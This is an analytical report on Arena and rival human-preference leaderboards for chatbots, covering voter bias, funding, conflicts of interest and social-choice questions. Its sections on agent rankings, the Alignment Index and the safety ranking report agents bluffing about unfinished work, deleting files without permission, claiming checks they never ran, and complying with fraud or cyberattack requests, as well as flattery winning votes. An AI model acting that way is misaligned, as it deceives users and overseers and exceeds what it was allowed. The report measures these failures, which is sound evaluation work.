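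By June 2026, Prolific's study had covered 51 models and collected 50,769 votes that picked a clear winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged. Yet some models ranked three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain, or the reverse. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model did better in the United States, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models did better in Britain.

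Both findings can be true. If a model wins 50% of its battles in one country and 52% in another, nationality is almost no help in predicting how any one person will vote. But a gap of two percentage points equals about 14 Arena points, enough to move a model past several others in the middle of a ranking, where scores are close.

In about 17% of the clear votes, people chose an overall winner that they had marked as worse on at least one of the four qualities, which a single vote would not have shown. But the extra questions added less information than their number suggests, because one underlying factor explained 65% of the variation across all five verdicts. People seem mostly to have reported the same general impression several times. They also declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% for the overall winner, perhaps because an ordinary chat about cooking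 or sport gives them little reason to judge a model's safety.

HUMAINE also measured flattery, which the studies of Arena's style did not. An AI judge rated how sycophantic each answer was. With the strength of the two models held constant, an answer one standard deviation more flattering had 12% better odds of winning, equivalent to about 20 Arena points. Wordier answers had slightly worse odds, but the AI judge rated wordiness, while Arena and Showdown used token counts, so the results for length don't directly conflict. A more representative sample evidently doesn't remove the reward for flattery.

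The sample covers only two countries, and the weighting can't correct for characteristics that Prolific didn't include, such as education or willingness to do paid studies online. Prolific also profits from the argument for recruited evaluators. In a company update, Sinha (2025) wrote that leading AI laboratories had used Prolific's verified experts to evaluate their models.

### The French public arena

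In October 2024 the French government opened Compar:IA, the source of the votes used in the stylometric study of French answers. Its main purpose was to collect French-language data, which was scarce. Only 0.16% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, for example, was French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, trace the project to the question of how to provide French training data while respecting copyright. The project also aims to teach the public that chatbots differ, and after each vote it shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy they used.

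The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, DINUM, run the service, which is open source and doesn't make money from its users. Companies including Google and Microsoft initially donated the computing credits, but the project now pays for the models itself. PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation, helped develop the ranking, which appeared in November 2025. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, and the team calls the positions indicative.

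By 7 February 2026, Compar:IA had drawn more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts were in French. The government publishes conversations, votes and reactions to individual messages under an open licence, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations in which an AI model detects personal data. Developers can't use all of the data for training, because the licences of proprietary models and some open ones restrict how others may use the models' answers. Eight of the 25 people who answered a survey about their use of the data said they had used it to train models.

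Having a public operator changes who controls the data, but it doesn't by itself make the users representative of the population. Compar:IA requires no account and doesn't ask users their age, job or education, which protects privacy and makes it easy to take part. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that users select themselves and tend to be interested in AI or digital tools, and that the results can't be weighted to match the population. People may also avoid entering confidential work because the government could publish it, so professional uses are probably rare.

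Outreach may considerably change who votes on Compar:IA. Pix, a French platform for digital skills, has added the service to its AI course, and the Compar:IA team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026. The course usefully broadens the service's audience beyond enthusiasts, since many of these students would never have visited an arena on their own. But if even a fraction of them vote, the ranking could come to reflect young people's preferences. Age was the strongest demographic influence in HUMAINE, and Compar:IA does not record users' ages, so it cannot correct the ranking for them. The team is considering optional questions about users and separate arenas for professional groups.

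### Cost, scale and the top ranks

| Arena | Scale | Cost of participation | Known about voters | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's expert ranking | About 5.5% of prompts | Free use of models | Very little | Self-selected voters whose expertise is a guess |
| Showdown | 108,176 battles by November 2025 | Free use of models | Age, country, education, language and job | Young, highly educated data workers |
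| HUMAINE | 50,769 clear votes by June 2026 | About £2.25 per session | Country, age, ethnicity and politics | People who join paid studies in two countries |
| Compar:IA | Over 250,000 votes by February 2026 | Free use, publicly funded | Language | People interested in AI and those reached through schools |

Prolific pays £9 an hour, and a session typically takes 15 minutes. At that rate, the 9.2 million text votes that Arena had by November 2026 would cost about £21 million in pay alone. A representative arena could find broad differences with far fewer votes, but separating the leaders would still take a lot. HUMAINE's clear votes give each model about 2,000 appearances, for a margin of roughly ±15 points between evenly matched models. In September 2026, all of Arena's top ten models were within 15 points of each other. Prolific's estimates are therefore less precise but cover a more relevant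 group of people, and its estimates for a single age group are less precise still.

The alternatives alter the top ranks, most clearly when they use different prompts. Sonnet 4.5's rise on expert prompts and MiniMax-M1's in mathematics are too large to be just a reordering of closely matched models. The standing of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also depends on the task. The median reasoning model gained 15 points on Arena's expert prompts, while other models lost 9. On Showdown, reasoning helped Claude with difficult questions, but there were too few of them to improve its overall position consistently. In HUMAINE's everyday conversations, reasoning models finished in the bottom half.

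Rankings based on different groups of voters have agreed on some top models and disagreed on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro led both HUMAINE's first published ranking and Arena's equal-weight occupational ranking. But DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025 came second in HUMAINE and wasn't among the top 30 in that Arena ranking. The two rankings used different prompts, dates and lists of models, and Arena corrected its scores for style, so the voters may account for only part of the difference.

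HUMAINE's own subgroups allow a cleaner comparison. Young Americans had a different favourite from the sample as a whole, so age could affect which model came first. The later differences between Britain and the United States mostly affected the middle of the ranking. In June 2026, Prolific adjusted the ranking for its estimates of the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence. The top four models kept their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

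## A leaderboard paid by the companies it ranks (May 2025 to December 2026)

Since September 2025, Arena has sold analysis of its users' votes, and its customers include companies it ranks. It had voters before it had customers, unlike Scale AI and Prolific, which were already selling human judgment when they built their arenas.

### From student project to $3.1 billion

In spring 2025 the founders announced they were starting a company. Some of them had recently graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the site, which needed bug fixes, logins and a chat history. LMArena admitted that they hadn't fully worked out a business model, but said they knew AI companies wanted neutral evaluations "to speed up model development".

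| Date | Step | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million in seed funding | $600 million | |
| September 2025 | Launch of the paid service, AI Evaluations | | |
| January 2026 | $150 million in new funding | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | Revenue milestone | | $100 million |
| 8 October 2026 | $200 million in new funding | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

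In January, LMArena confirmed the first two rounds but gave no valuation. The $600 million valuation comes from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) reported the January valuation, which includes the money raised. Arena announced both the October round and its valuation. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) cites TechCrunch for the January revenue figure.

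Annualised revenue is recent income scaled up to a year. When Angelopoulos announced in June that Arena's had passed $100 million, the company was taking in a little over $8 million a month and hadn't necessarily earned $100 million in total. It also can't count on the same income next year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Angelopoulos acknowledged customers pay for what they use, not for a recurring subscription. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, revenue rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts a customer runs, so Arena earns more when developers test more.

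### What a developer buys

LMArena offers AI Evaluations to AI laboratories, other companies and independent developers. It promised buyers detailed evaluations based on its visitors' feedback, representative samples of that feedback so they can check the results, and a guaranteed delivery time. LMArena says the service is meant to show customers their models' strengths and weaknesses so they can improve the models. The service covers unreleased models as well as public ones.

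A developer can learn much less from the public leaderboard. It can see that voters prefer a rival's model, and the separate rankings for coding or creative writing help show for which kinds of task, but it can't tell from a score which of its model's habits lost the votes.

Suppose a model wins half of its battles overall. On one prompt in ten it asks the user a clarifying question before answering, and it wins only 30% of those battles. The public table would show an average model, but an analysis of the lost battles could reveal the pattern. If the developer then trained the model to answer those prompts at once and it won half of those battles, its overall win rate would rise to 52%, a gain of about 14 rating points.

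The change might be a mistake for everyone else. Someone drafting a contract may welcome a clarifying question, even though someone comparing chatbots for fun has little patience for one. A developer that gets the analysis before release can make the change while the model is still in training, so people who have never heard of Arena get the version its voters preferred.

The example is invented, and the announcements of the service and of the January funding don't name a customer that changed a model in this way. But Arena is open about this aim. In January it wrote that laboratories need "actionable feedback" on how to improve, and in *How It Works* it tells visitors that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models "for people like you".

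In October 2026 Arena described a training method that combines preferences with explicit grading criteria, using five million of its votes. The method raised FLUX.2-dev, an image model with downloadable weights, to second place on Arena's own text-to-image ranking. Arena's visitors supplied the training votes and also vote on that ranking, so the result is good evidence that the method satisfies them and much weaker evidence that other people would like the images better.

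### The conflict of interest

Arena now depends on income from companies whose products it ranks. It could favour these customers without falsifying a score, through its decisions about which unreleased models to test, how often each one appears, which votes to discard and which new rankings to open.

A company that tests twenty private variants presumably pays Arena more than a company that tests one, so the strict limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues recommended would now reduce Arena's revenue. Investors valued Arena in October at about 31 times the annualised revenue it had reported in June, which makes sense only if they expect sales to grow greatly.

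When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method, without preferential treatment, and to score all publicly released models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep the leaderboard free to read and to offer flexible prices to open-weight developers and nonprofit institutions.

The founders had already given a business reason for keeping such promises, saying the company can't succeed without its users' trust. This seems right about blatant favouritism, since Arena also sells to businesses that are choosing between models and have no use for inflated scores. The argument is weaker for small favours that nobody would notice, such as testing a customer's model sooner or opening a category where that model does well.

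Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can catch an error in the calculation but can't learn whether paying customers get more tests. The disputes over the site haven't produced a documented case of Arena changing a score for a customer. But the most thorough audit, by Singh and colleagues, stopped in April 2025, five months before the service had any customers.

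Developers who pay have an advantage even if the scoring is perfectly neutral. Every developer can see the public scores, but a paying one also learns why voters rejected its model and can fix the cause before the next test, which may raise its rank. Flexible pricing reduces a small laboratory's disadvantage only if the laboratory can afford the service and has the staff to act on the results.

Arena now also competes on its own leaderboards. In February 2026 it released Max, a router that sends each prompt to the model it predicts will answer best, based on Arena's votes. In October it advertised a new version of Max as matching the leading models on its agent ranking at 37% lower cost. That month Arena was publishing the ranking, selling advice to the companies on it and using its results to promote its own product. In February it had also begun funding outside research on AI evaluation.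 This funding could pay for useful criticism, but some of the people best placed to audit Arena may come to depend on the money.

### Measuring what agents do

Votes work less well when a model spends an hour on a job than when it writes a paragraph. In Agent Mode, which opened in spring 2026, a visitor hands over a task such as building a website or researching a market, and the model uses tools to carry it out. Angelopoulos presented the resulting ranking as a measure of "objective task completion and hallucination rates". When it opened the ranking in June, Arena (2026) based it on these signals:

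| Signal | What Arena counts | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | User |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after causing an error | Computer |
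| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

"Objective" describes the last two fairly well, but the first is a user's opinion of whether the task succeeded. That may be the best available measure of a poem or a holiday plan, but it doesn't test whether a program works. "Hallucination" is also narrower here than its usual meaning of inventing facts. An agent that made up a court case would pass this check as long as it used real tools.

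The statistics are simpler than for battles because there is no opponent. Arena assigns the main model to each session at random. For each signal, it then calculates

net improvement = average result with this model − average result if every model were used equally often

If users approve 70% of tasks with one model and the average across models is 62%, that model's net improvement is 8 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and averages the signals into one score.

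As with battles, random assignment doesn't control who visits. Three of the five results in the average come from users' reactions, and users choose the tasks. In one week Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging it. Their combined share, about 26%, is almost the same as coding's share of prompts on the text site in mid-2025. Research made up 10.8% of the week's tasks and creating documents 9.1%.

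Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave out part of a job and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who can't read code can't easily tell, and may click "approve" and say thank you, in which case two of the signals would reward the agent for deceiving them.

Arena revised the signals on 18 November 2026. It had already tried to make its other rankings depend less on votes alone. Arena says it launched a ranking in July that combines preference with factual accuracy. Later that month it added AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted. If Arena calibrates AutoEval to past votes, the scores still reflect the tastes of earlier voters.

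### The Alignment Index

Arena announced its Alignment Index the same day as the October funding. The index compares 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions and is meant to measure whether the models act as people intend. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) lists three kinds of failure: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

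Arena reported that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading ones deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. Users could easily miss both failures when they click an approval button, so the index does measure something that votes don't.

Arena defines these failures, and some definitions require more judgment than others. A session's record can show whether an agent ran a test it claims to have run. But if a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes old drafts, someone has to decide whether the request covered that, and how serious a deleted file is compared with a wrong citation. These decisions affect the ranking of companies that may be Arena's customers, and a high rank is valuable to anyone selling agents to businesses.

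With 90,000 sessions to mark, Arena presumably relied heavily on AI models as judges. In September, its own research found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. At that rate, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose its own in 68%. The research tested choices between answers, so the bias may not apply to spotting a deleted file, but Arena needs to rule it out because its index ranks the companies that make the judges.

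Spread evenly, the 90,000 sessions also give each model only about 3,300. If a model deletes something without permission in 1% of its sessions, that is 33 cases, and the rate has a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point either way. The index couldn't reliably distinguish that model from one with a rate of 1.4%. Large differences between models would still be clear, but neighbouring places on the index may mean little.

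### Dangerous requests

On 3 December 2026 Arena published a separate safety ranking that did not use users' votes. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model should refuse and found 735, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in an environment cut off from the internet and from real accounts. Other AI models judged whether the model being tested had helped.

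On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words.

M3.1 Flash complied on 44.2% of individual attempts, but over five attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If the 44.2% rate had applied equally to every request, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some kinds of request much more consistently than others.

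The site's users still influence these results through what they ask. The models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests but only 11.6% of cyberattack requests, so the same models would look less safe if users asked for more help with fraud and less with cyberattacks. The first edition left out GPT, Claude and Gemini, but Arena called it a preview and planned to test proprietary models in the same way.

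## Do Arena voters set the style of widely used models?

The most serious criticism of Arena is that if developers adjust their chatbots to win votes, a small, self-selected group influences how those chatbots talk to everyone, including people who have never visited the site. Surge AI, which makes this argument most forcefully, claims that an industry competing for a rank that rewards polished falsehoods will build models that produce them. Its post quotes the essayist Gwern, who wants the site's operators to consider "at what point they are doing more harm than good". In a post promoting Antidote, its rival to Arena, Surge AI adds that almost nobody visits Arena to evaluate models, and that people vote in order to get free access to the best ones.

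The problem may grow as models improve. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking the site about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and getting two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points. Goedecke couldn't tell which was better. When voters can't compare the content, length and friendliness can influence the vote more.

The criticism holds only if Arena's voters want something that other people don't, their votes change the ranks, developers respond to the ranks, and that response reaches the models people use. The evidence is weakest for the last condition.

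### How unusual are the voters' tastes?

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compares 10,000 English-language Arena battles from summer 2024 with two collections of judgments from recruited people. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged every pair of answers. In PRISM, a demographically varied group judged answers from conversations about values and controversial subjects. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which answer in each pair had more of a given trait, and the researchers checked how often people had chosen that answer. The table converts their agreement scores into percentages, where 50% means no association.

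| The chosen answer... | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| was longer | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| had more structured formatting | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| was more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| was more polite | 51% | 71% | 63% |
| complimented the user's question more | 57% | 74% | 58% |
| agreed more with a user who was wrong | 65% | 32% | 46% |
| refused more | 13% | 59% | 34% |

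Arena's voters like long, neatly formatted answers, but the recruited annotators liked them more. Arena's voters stand out instead for very rarely choosing a refusal, being indifferent to politeness, and tending to prefer the answer that goes along with a user's mistake. This last preference is the most worrying, and it is direct evidence that one kind of flattery wins votes on Arena. But the two answers differed in this way in only about 5% of the Arena battles, and the result depends on Gemini recognising that the user was wrong. The three groups also judged different answers to different prompts, which could explain part of the differences between them.

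*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found the same dislike of refusals. The researchers trained a small neural network to find 32 recurring differences between paired answers, instead of choosing traits in advance. They had an AI model describe each difference in words, then estimated its effect on the vote with answer length held constant. They left out most mathematics and coding questions. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. Structured formatting did well across the study's seven datasets, so the preference for it isn't unique to Arena.

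Voters reward accuracy as well as appearance. They chose the more accurate answer about two-thirds of the time, though less reliably than the recruited annotators did. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) also found strong preferences for clarity, accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness in Arena's data. Users particularly valued concise code, and they cared more about creativity and humour when asking about the arts. The paper attributes the general pattern partly to the many weak models in the dataset.

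Some critics assume that the voters are typical users. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that preference leaderboards measure how well answers persuade such users. If so, the problem is how people in general judge answers, and a more representative group of voters wouldn't fix it.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Votes clearly move ranks, and near the top it can take very few. Huang and colleagues took 57,477 public Arena votes and looked for the smallest deletion that would change the leader. Nobody could test every possible combination, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models:

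gap after deletion ≈ current gap − total contribution of the deleted votes

They deleted the votes with the largest contributions and recalculated all the scores to confirm the result. The search can miss a fragile ranking, but the changes it finds are real.

Deleting two votes was enough. In both battles, the model GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker opponent, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Without those defeats, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. Related arenas were sturdier, though still sensitive:

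| Ranking | Deletions that changed first place | Share of all votes or games |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust of the AI rankings, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully prepared questions. It also compared only six models.

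These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the deletions for their effect. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The basketball result suggests that the fragility comes mainly from close competition, which can occur in any ranking. Readers can spot near-ties from Arena's ranges of possible ranks, but the ranges don't remove the fragility. When Huang and colleagues used rankings based on confidence intervals, they still found cases where a model lost its sole lead after a few deletions.

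Some real votes are nearly random. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts in the July 2025 release that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Deliberate manipulation could affect the rankings more. Huang and colleagues cite research by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, changed the top ranks. Goedecke points out that a company could easily recognise its own model's answers because it serves them, but has no evidence that any company has used this to cheat.

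Swapping the ranks of two versions of GPT-4 hardly affects the people who use them, though. Voters can change how chatbots write only by favouring the same habits over many thousands of battles, as they do with length. The deleted-vote result shows that first place can depend on luck, which is a good reason not to tune a model to reach it.

### Can a developer ignore the voters?

Meta tuned a model for the ranking, and Google and xAI have advertised their places on it, so at least some developers care about the voters' approval. But a company can do well without a high rank. At the end of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Willison preferred for daily use, was 20th on Arena. That month it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, where it processed 1.21 trillion tokens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested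 OpenRouter's usage figures as an alternative ranking, since its customers have real work to do and reasons to choose carefully.

OpenRouter's customers aren't the general public either. They also care about price, and one large customer can shift the figures. Still, Anthropic had a popular product that Arena's voters ranked well below its rivals, and it had little commercial reason to make the product write more like those rivals. The ranking probably influences companies that want attention for a launch more than companies whose customers are programmers.

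### How released models changed

Caoui found that answers on Arena became longer and more heavily formatted between 2024 and 2025, but different models were on the site in the two periods. Trends in style are also hard to measure from Arena's logs, because the length of a model's answers can change when visitors ask different questions. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, only some of the unchanged models had stable answer lengths.

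Findeis and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2026 update of their paper. They gave the same 500 Arena prompts to successive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and compared the answers with those of GPT-4o. A model's score for a trait is

share of prompts where it showed more of the trait − share where it showed less

A score of 1 means that the model always showed more of the trait than GPT-4o, and −1 that it always showed less.

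| Model | Length | Bold and italics | Emoji | Compliments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
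| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The three companies' models changed in different ways. Claude's answers gained bold type, but their length hardly changed after Sonnet 4. OpenAI's became much shorter and plainer after GPT-5 Chat. Google's stayed long and heavily formatted but lost most of their compliments. Emoji use barely changed for any of the three. A second AI annotator, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced broadly similar results for length and formatting.

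This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Arena's voters set the style for the whole industry. If they did, OpenAI would probably have kept the length and formatting that win votes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led Arena for months, complimented users far more than GPT-4o did. Gemini 3 Pro mostly stopped complimenting users and wrote less, but still took first place at launch. Its greater ability may have made up for any votes it lost as a result, but Google evidently didn't need the compliments to win.

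The experimental Maverick is an example of a model tuned to voters. Compared with the released version, it scored 0.97 for length and 0.92 for compliments. None of the ten models in the table comes close to both figures, although the comparison is rough because those models were scored against a different reference model. According to Zuckerberg's remarks, quoted in Willison (2025), the released Maverick had no such tuning, so Meta's best-documented response to the voters never reached the people who downloaded the model.

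The released models show no trend in refusing or in agreeing with a mistaken user, the two behaviors on which the voters' tastes are most unusual. All ten models were within 0.02 of GPT-4o on both. But this test had little chance of finding a change, because the researchers had filtered out offensive prompts, which are the most likely to draw refusals, and probably few of the remaining prompts contained a mistake to agree with.

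The table also starts late, because the GPT-4o version used for comparison dates from November 2024, when OpenAI and Google were already alternating in first place on Arena. If voters had shaped chatbots before then, the reference model would already reflect their influence, and these scores wouldn't show it.

### Other judges with the same tastes

Even a steady trend toward longer answers wouldn't show Arena's influence, because other human raters and AI judges also favor length. In MultiPref, where everyone judged the same answers, experts chose the longer one about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an AI judge, chose it about 70% of the time. A model could learn to write longer answers from any of these judgments, even if its developer had never used Arena. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges, and to a lesser extent non-experts, may rely on simpler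 rules than experts do.

Companies also learn from their own users, as Meta and xAI have said. After OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it said feedback from its own users had contributed to the problem. Other quirks come from a company's own training. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins far too often, which no group of voters is known to have wanted. OpenAI attributed this to mistakes in how it had trained the models' personality.

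Arena's voters are one of several influences that push length and formatting in the same direction, and probably not the strongest. They could still decide the outcome when a company uses Arena to choose between finished candidates. Findeis and colleagues measured what people reward and how models behave, but didn't estimate how much of the behaviour any one group caused.

Arena voters are more likely to have a distinct influence on models where they disagree with other judges, as they do about refusals. Movva and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena's votes with and without that preference. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, without reducing general performance. So a reward model can learn this preference from the votes, and a developer who looks for it can remove it. Mixing the votes with other data, as NVIDIA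 did, would also dilute it.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could measure the influence of Arena's votes directly. Arena's voters, a representative sample of the public, a company's own users and an AI judge would judge the same pairs of answers. The company would then train four copies of one model, each on one set of choices, with the same method and amount of data. If the copy trained on Arena's votes answered ordinary users' prompts in a different style from the others, the voters' tastes would be the cause. With 500 prompts, Findeis and colleagues had an error margin of about 0.08 on length, small enough to detect differences like those between successive versions of ChatGPT.

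That would show how votes can change a model. To find out how they have changed released models, researchers would need developers' records of which preference data went into each release, which candidates the company rejected, and how every candidate scored on Arena and in the company's own tests. If a company repeatedly released the candidate Arena's voters liked best when its own users preferred another, and the released models gave longer or more flattering answers, then the voters would have changed the product. Meta should know how its 27 private variants differed and why it released the plainer Maverick, and Arena collected the votes on them, but neither has published the full comparison.

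## Does open voting count as legitimate public input?

Arena's operators present voters' influence on chatbots as the site's purpose. In a 2025 explanation of how it works, LMArena wrote that "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress", and its description of itself uses the slogan "Prompt. Vote. Advance AI." A developer that builds what the voters like could therefore claim to have consulted the public. Whether that claim would be fair depends on who votes, what they think they are deciding and what happens to their votes.

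### The case for open voting

Voting on Arena is more open than the usual alternative, in which a developer chooses and hires raters, writes their instructions and generally keeps their judgments private. Anyone can vote on Arena for free, on questions they choose, without knowing which company's model wrote which answer. The site publishes the ranking and the code behind it, so outsiders can at least see how votes become scores.

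LMArena also argues that its unpaid voters care about the answers and include subject experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire. Some voters probably are experts, but outsiders can't tell how many.

Having many voters also helps. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that voting by diverse people gives more accurate answers to factual questions. If each voter had a 74% chance of recognising the right answer and they made their mistakes independently, a majority of 25 voters would be wrong about once in 200 times. But voters who share a preference for confident prose make the same mistakes, and adding more of them doesn't help.

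### What public input requires

Conitzer and colleagues ask who judges a model's answers, what criteria they use and how a developer combines their judgments. For the result to count as public input, it also seems necessary that participants know what they are deciding and that someone is accountable for the outcome.

In considering who should take part, Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone an AI system will affect. Since nobody can ask all of them, they suggest choosing a representative group, as citizens' assemblies try to do, or letting people elect or appoint delegates. Arena does neither. A teacher whose pupils use a chatbot every day is as free to vote as a hobbyist who visits after every launch, but is much less likely to have heard of the site.

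Arena tells voters that they influence chatbots in general, but not what a particular vote will do. People might vote differently if they knew they were choosing how a chatbot would talk to strangers.

The question voters answer is also vague, because the procedure Chen and colleagues describe doesn't define what makes one answer better. One person may vote for accuracy and another for a good joke. Companies that collect judgments for training often specify a criterion, such as which answer is more helpful or less biased.

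Arena's weakest point is accountability. The company writes the voting rules and decides which models appear, and it earns money from the developers it ranks. Developers may follow the votes, ignore them or use them in ways they never disclose. A voter who dislikes the result can complain or leave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that making AI democratic requires democratic governance, and it defines levels for measuring an organisation's progress. A site whose participants have no formal say over its rules would presumably rank low on such a scale.

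Arena does better on how it combines votes, at least in that it discloses its method. But the result can still be misleading if the voters are the wrong mix of people or disagree with one another.

### How the mix of voters picks the winner

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models differ only in style, one writing long answers and the other short ones. Hobbyist voters prefer the long style 65 to 35, and everyone else rejects it 60 to 40. If hobbyists cast 80% of the votes, the long style wins

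0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%

of battles. The table shows how its lead changes with the share of hobbyists.

| Hobbyists' share of votes | Long style wins | Lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | about +70 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 45% | about −35 |

Nobody's taste differs from one row to the next. The long style comes first whenever hobbyists cast more than 40% of the votes.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of voters. If hobbyists are 80% of voters, 1,000 votes would put the lead between about 49 and 93 points, and 100,000 votes would narrow that to between 68 and 73. But if hobbyists are 20% of the people who will use the models, the true figure is a 35-point deficit. Both ranges exclude that figure, the larger sample's with greater statistical confidence.

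Arena doesn't know which voters are hobbyists. If it did, it could correct the total by counting each hobbyist vote as a quarter of a vote and every other vote as four. That would lower the long style's share to 45%. But the estimate would then depend heavily on the 200 non-hobbyist votes out of 1,000, and its margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to 5.5. It would also assume that non-hobbyists who vote on Arena resemble those who don't.

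Reweighting also doesn't reveal disagreement. In the bottom row, the score doesn't show that a fifth of the population clearly prefers the losing style.

### One ranking for people who disagree

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers need it because training on human judgments already combines conflicting preferences, but in an opaque way.

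| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under a Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins an instant run-off, which eliminates C for having the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time by majority. The majorities form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest, A's win over B.

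All three methods are respectable. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions without letting one person dictate the result, so it would be unfair to fault Arena for lacking a perfect rule. But choosing a rule means choosing how to treat disagreement, and Arena's rule is close to Borda's.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for votes that depend on something the data don't record, such as the voter's income or purpose. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to such votes ranks the options by their average chance of beating the others, which is a Borda count in another form. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. At the best fit, the following holds for every option A:

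A's actual average win rate = average over opponents B of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

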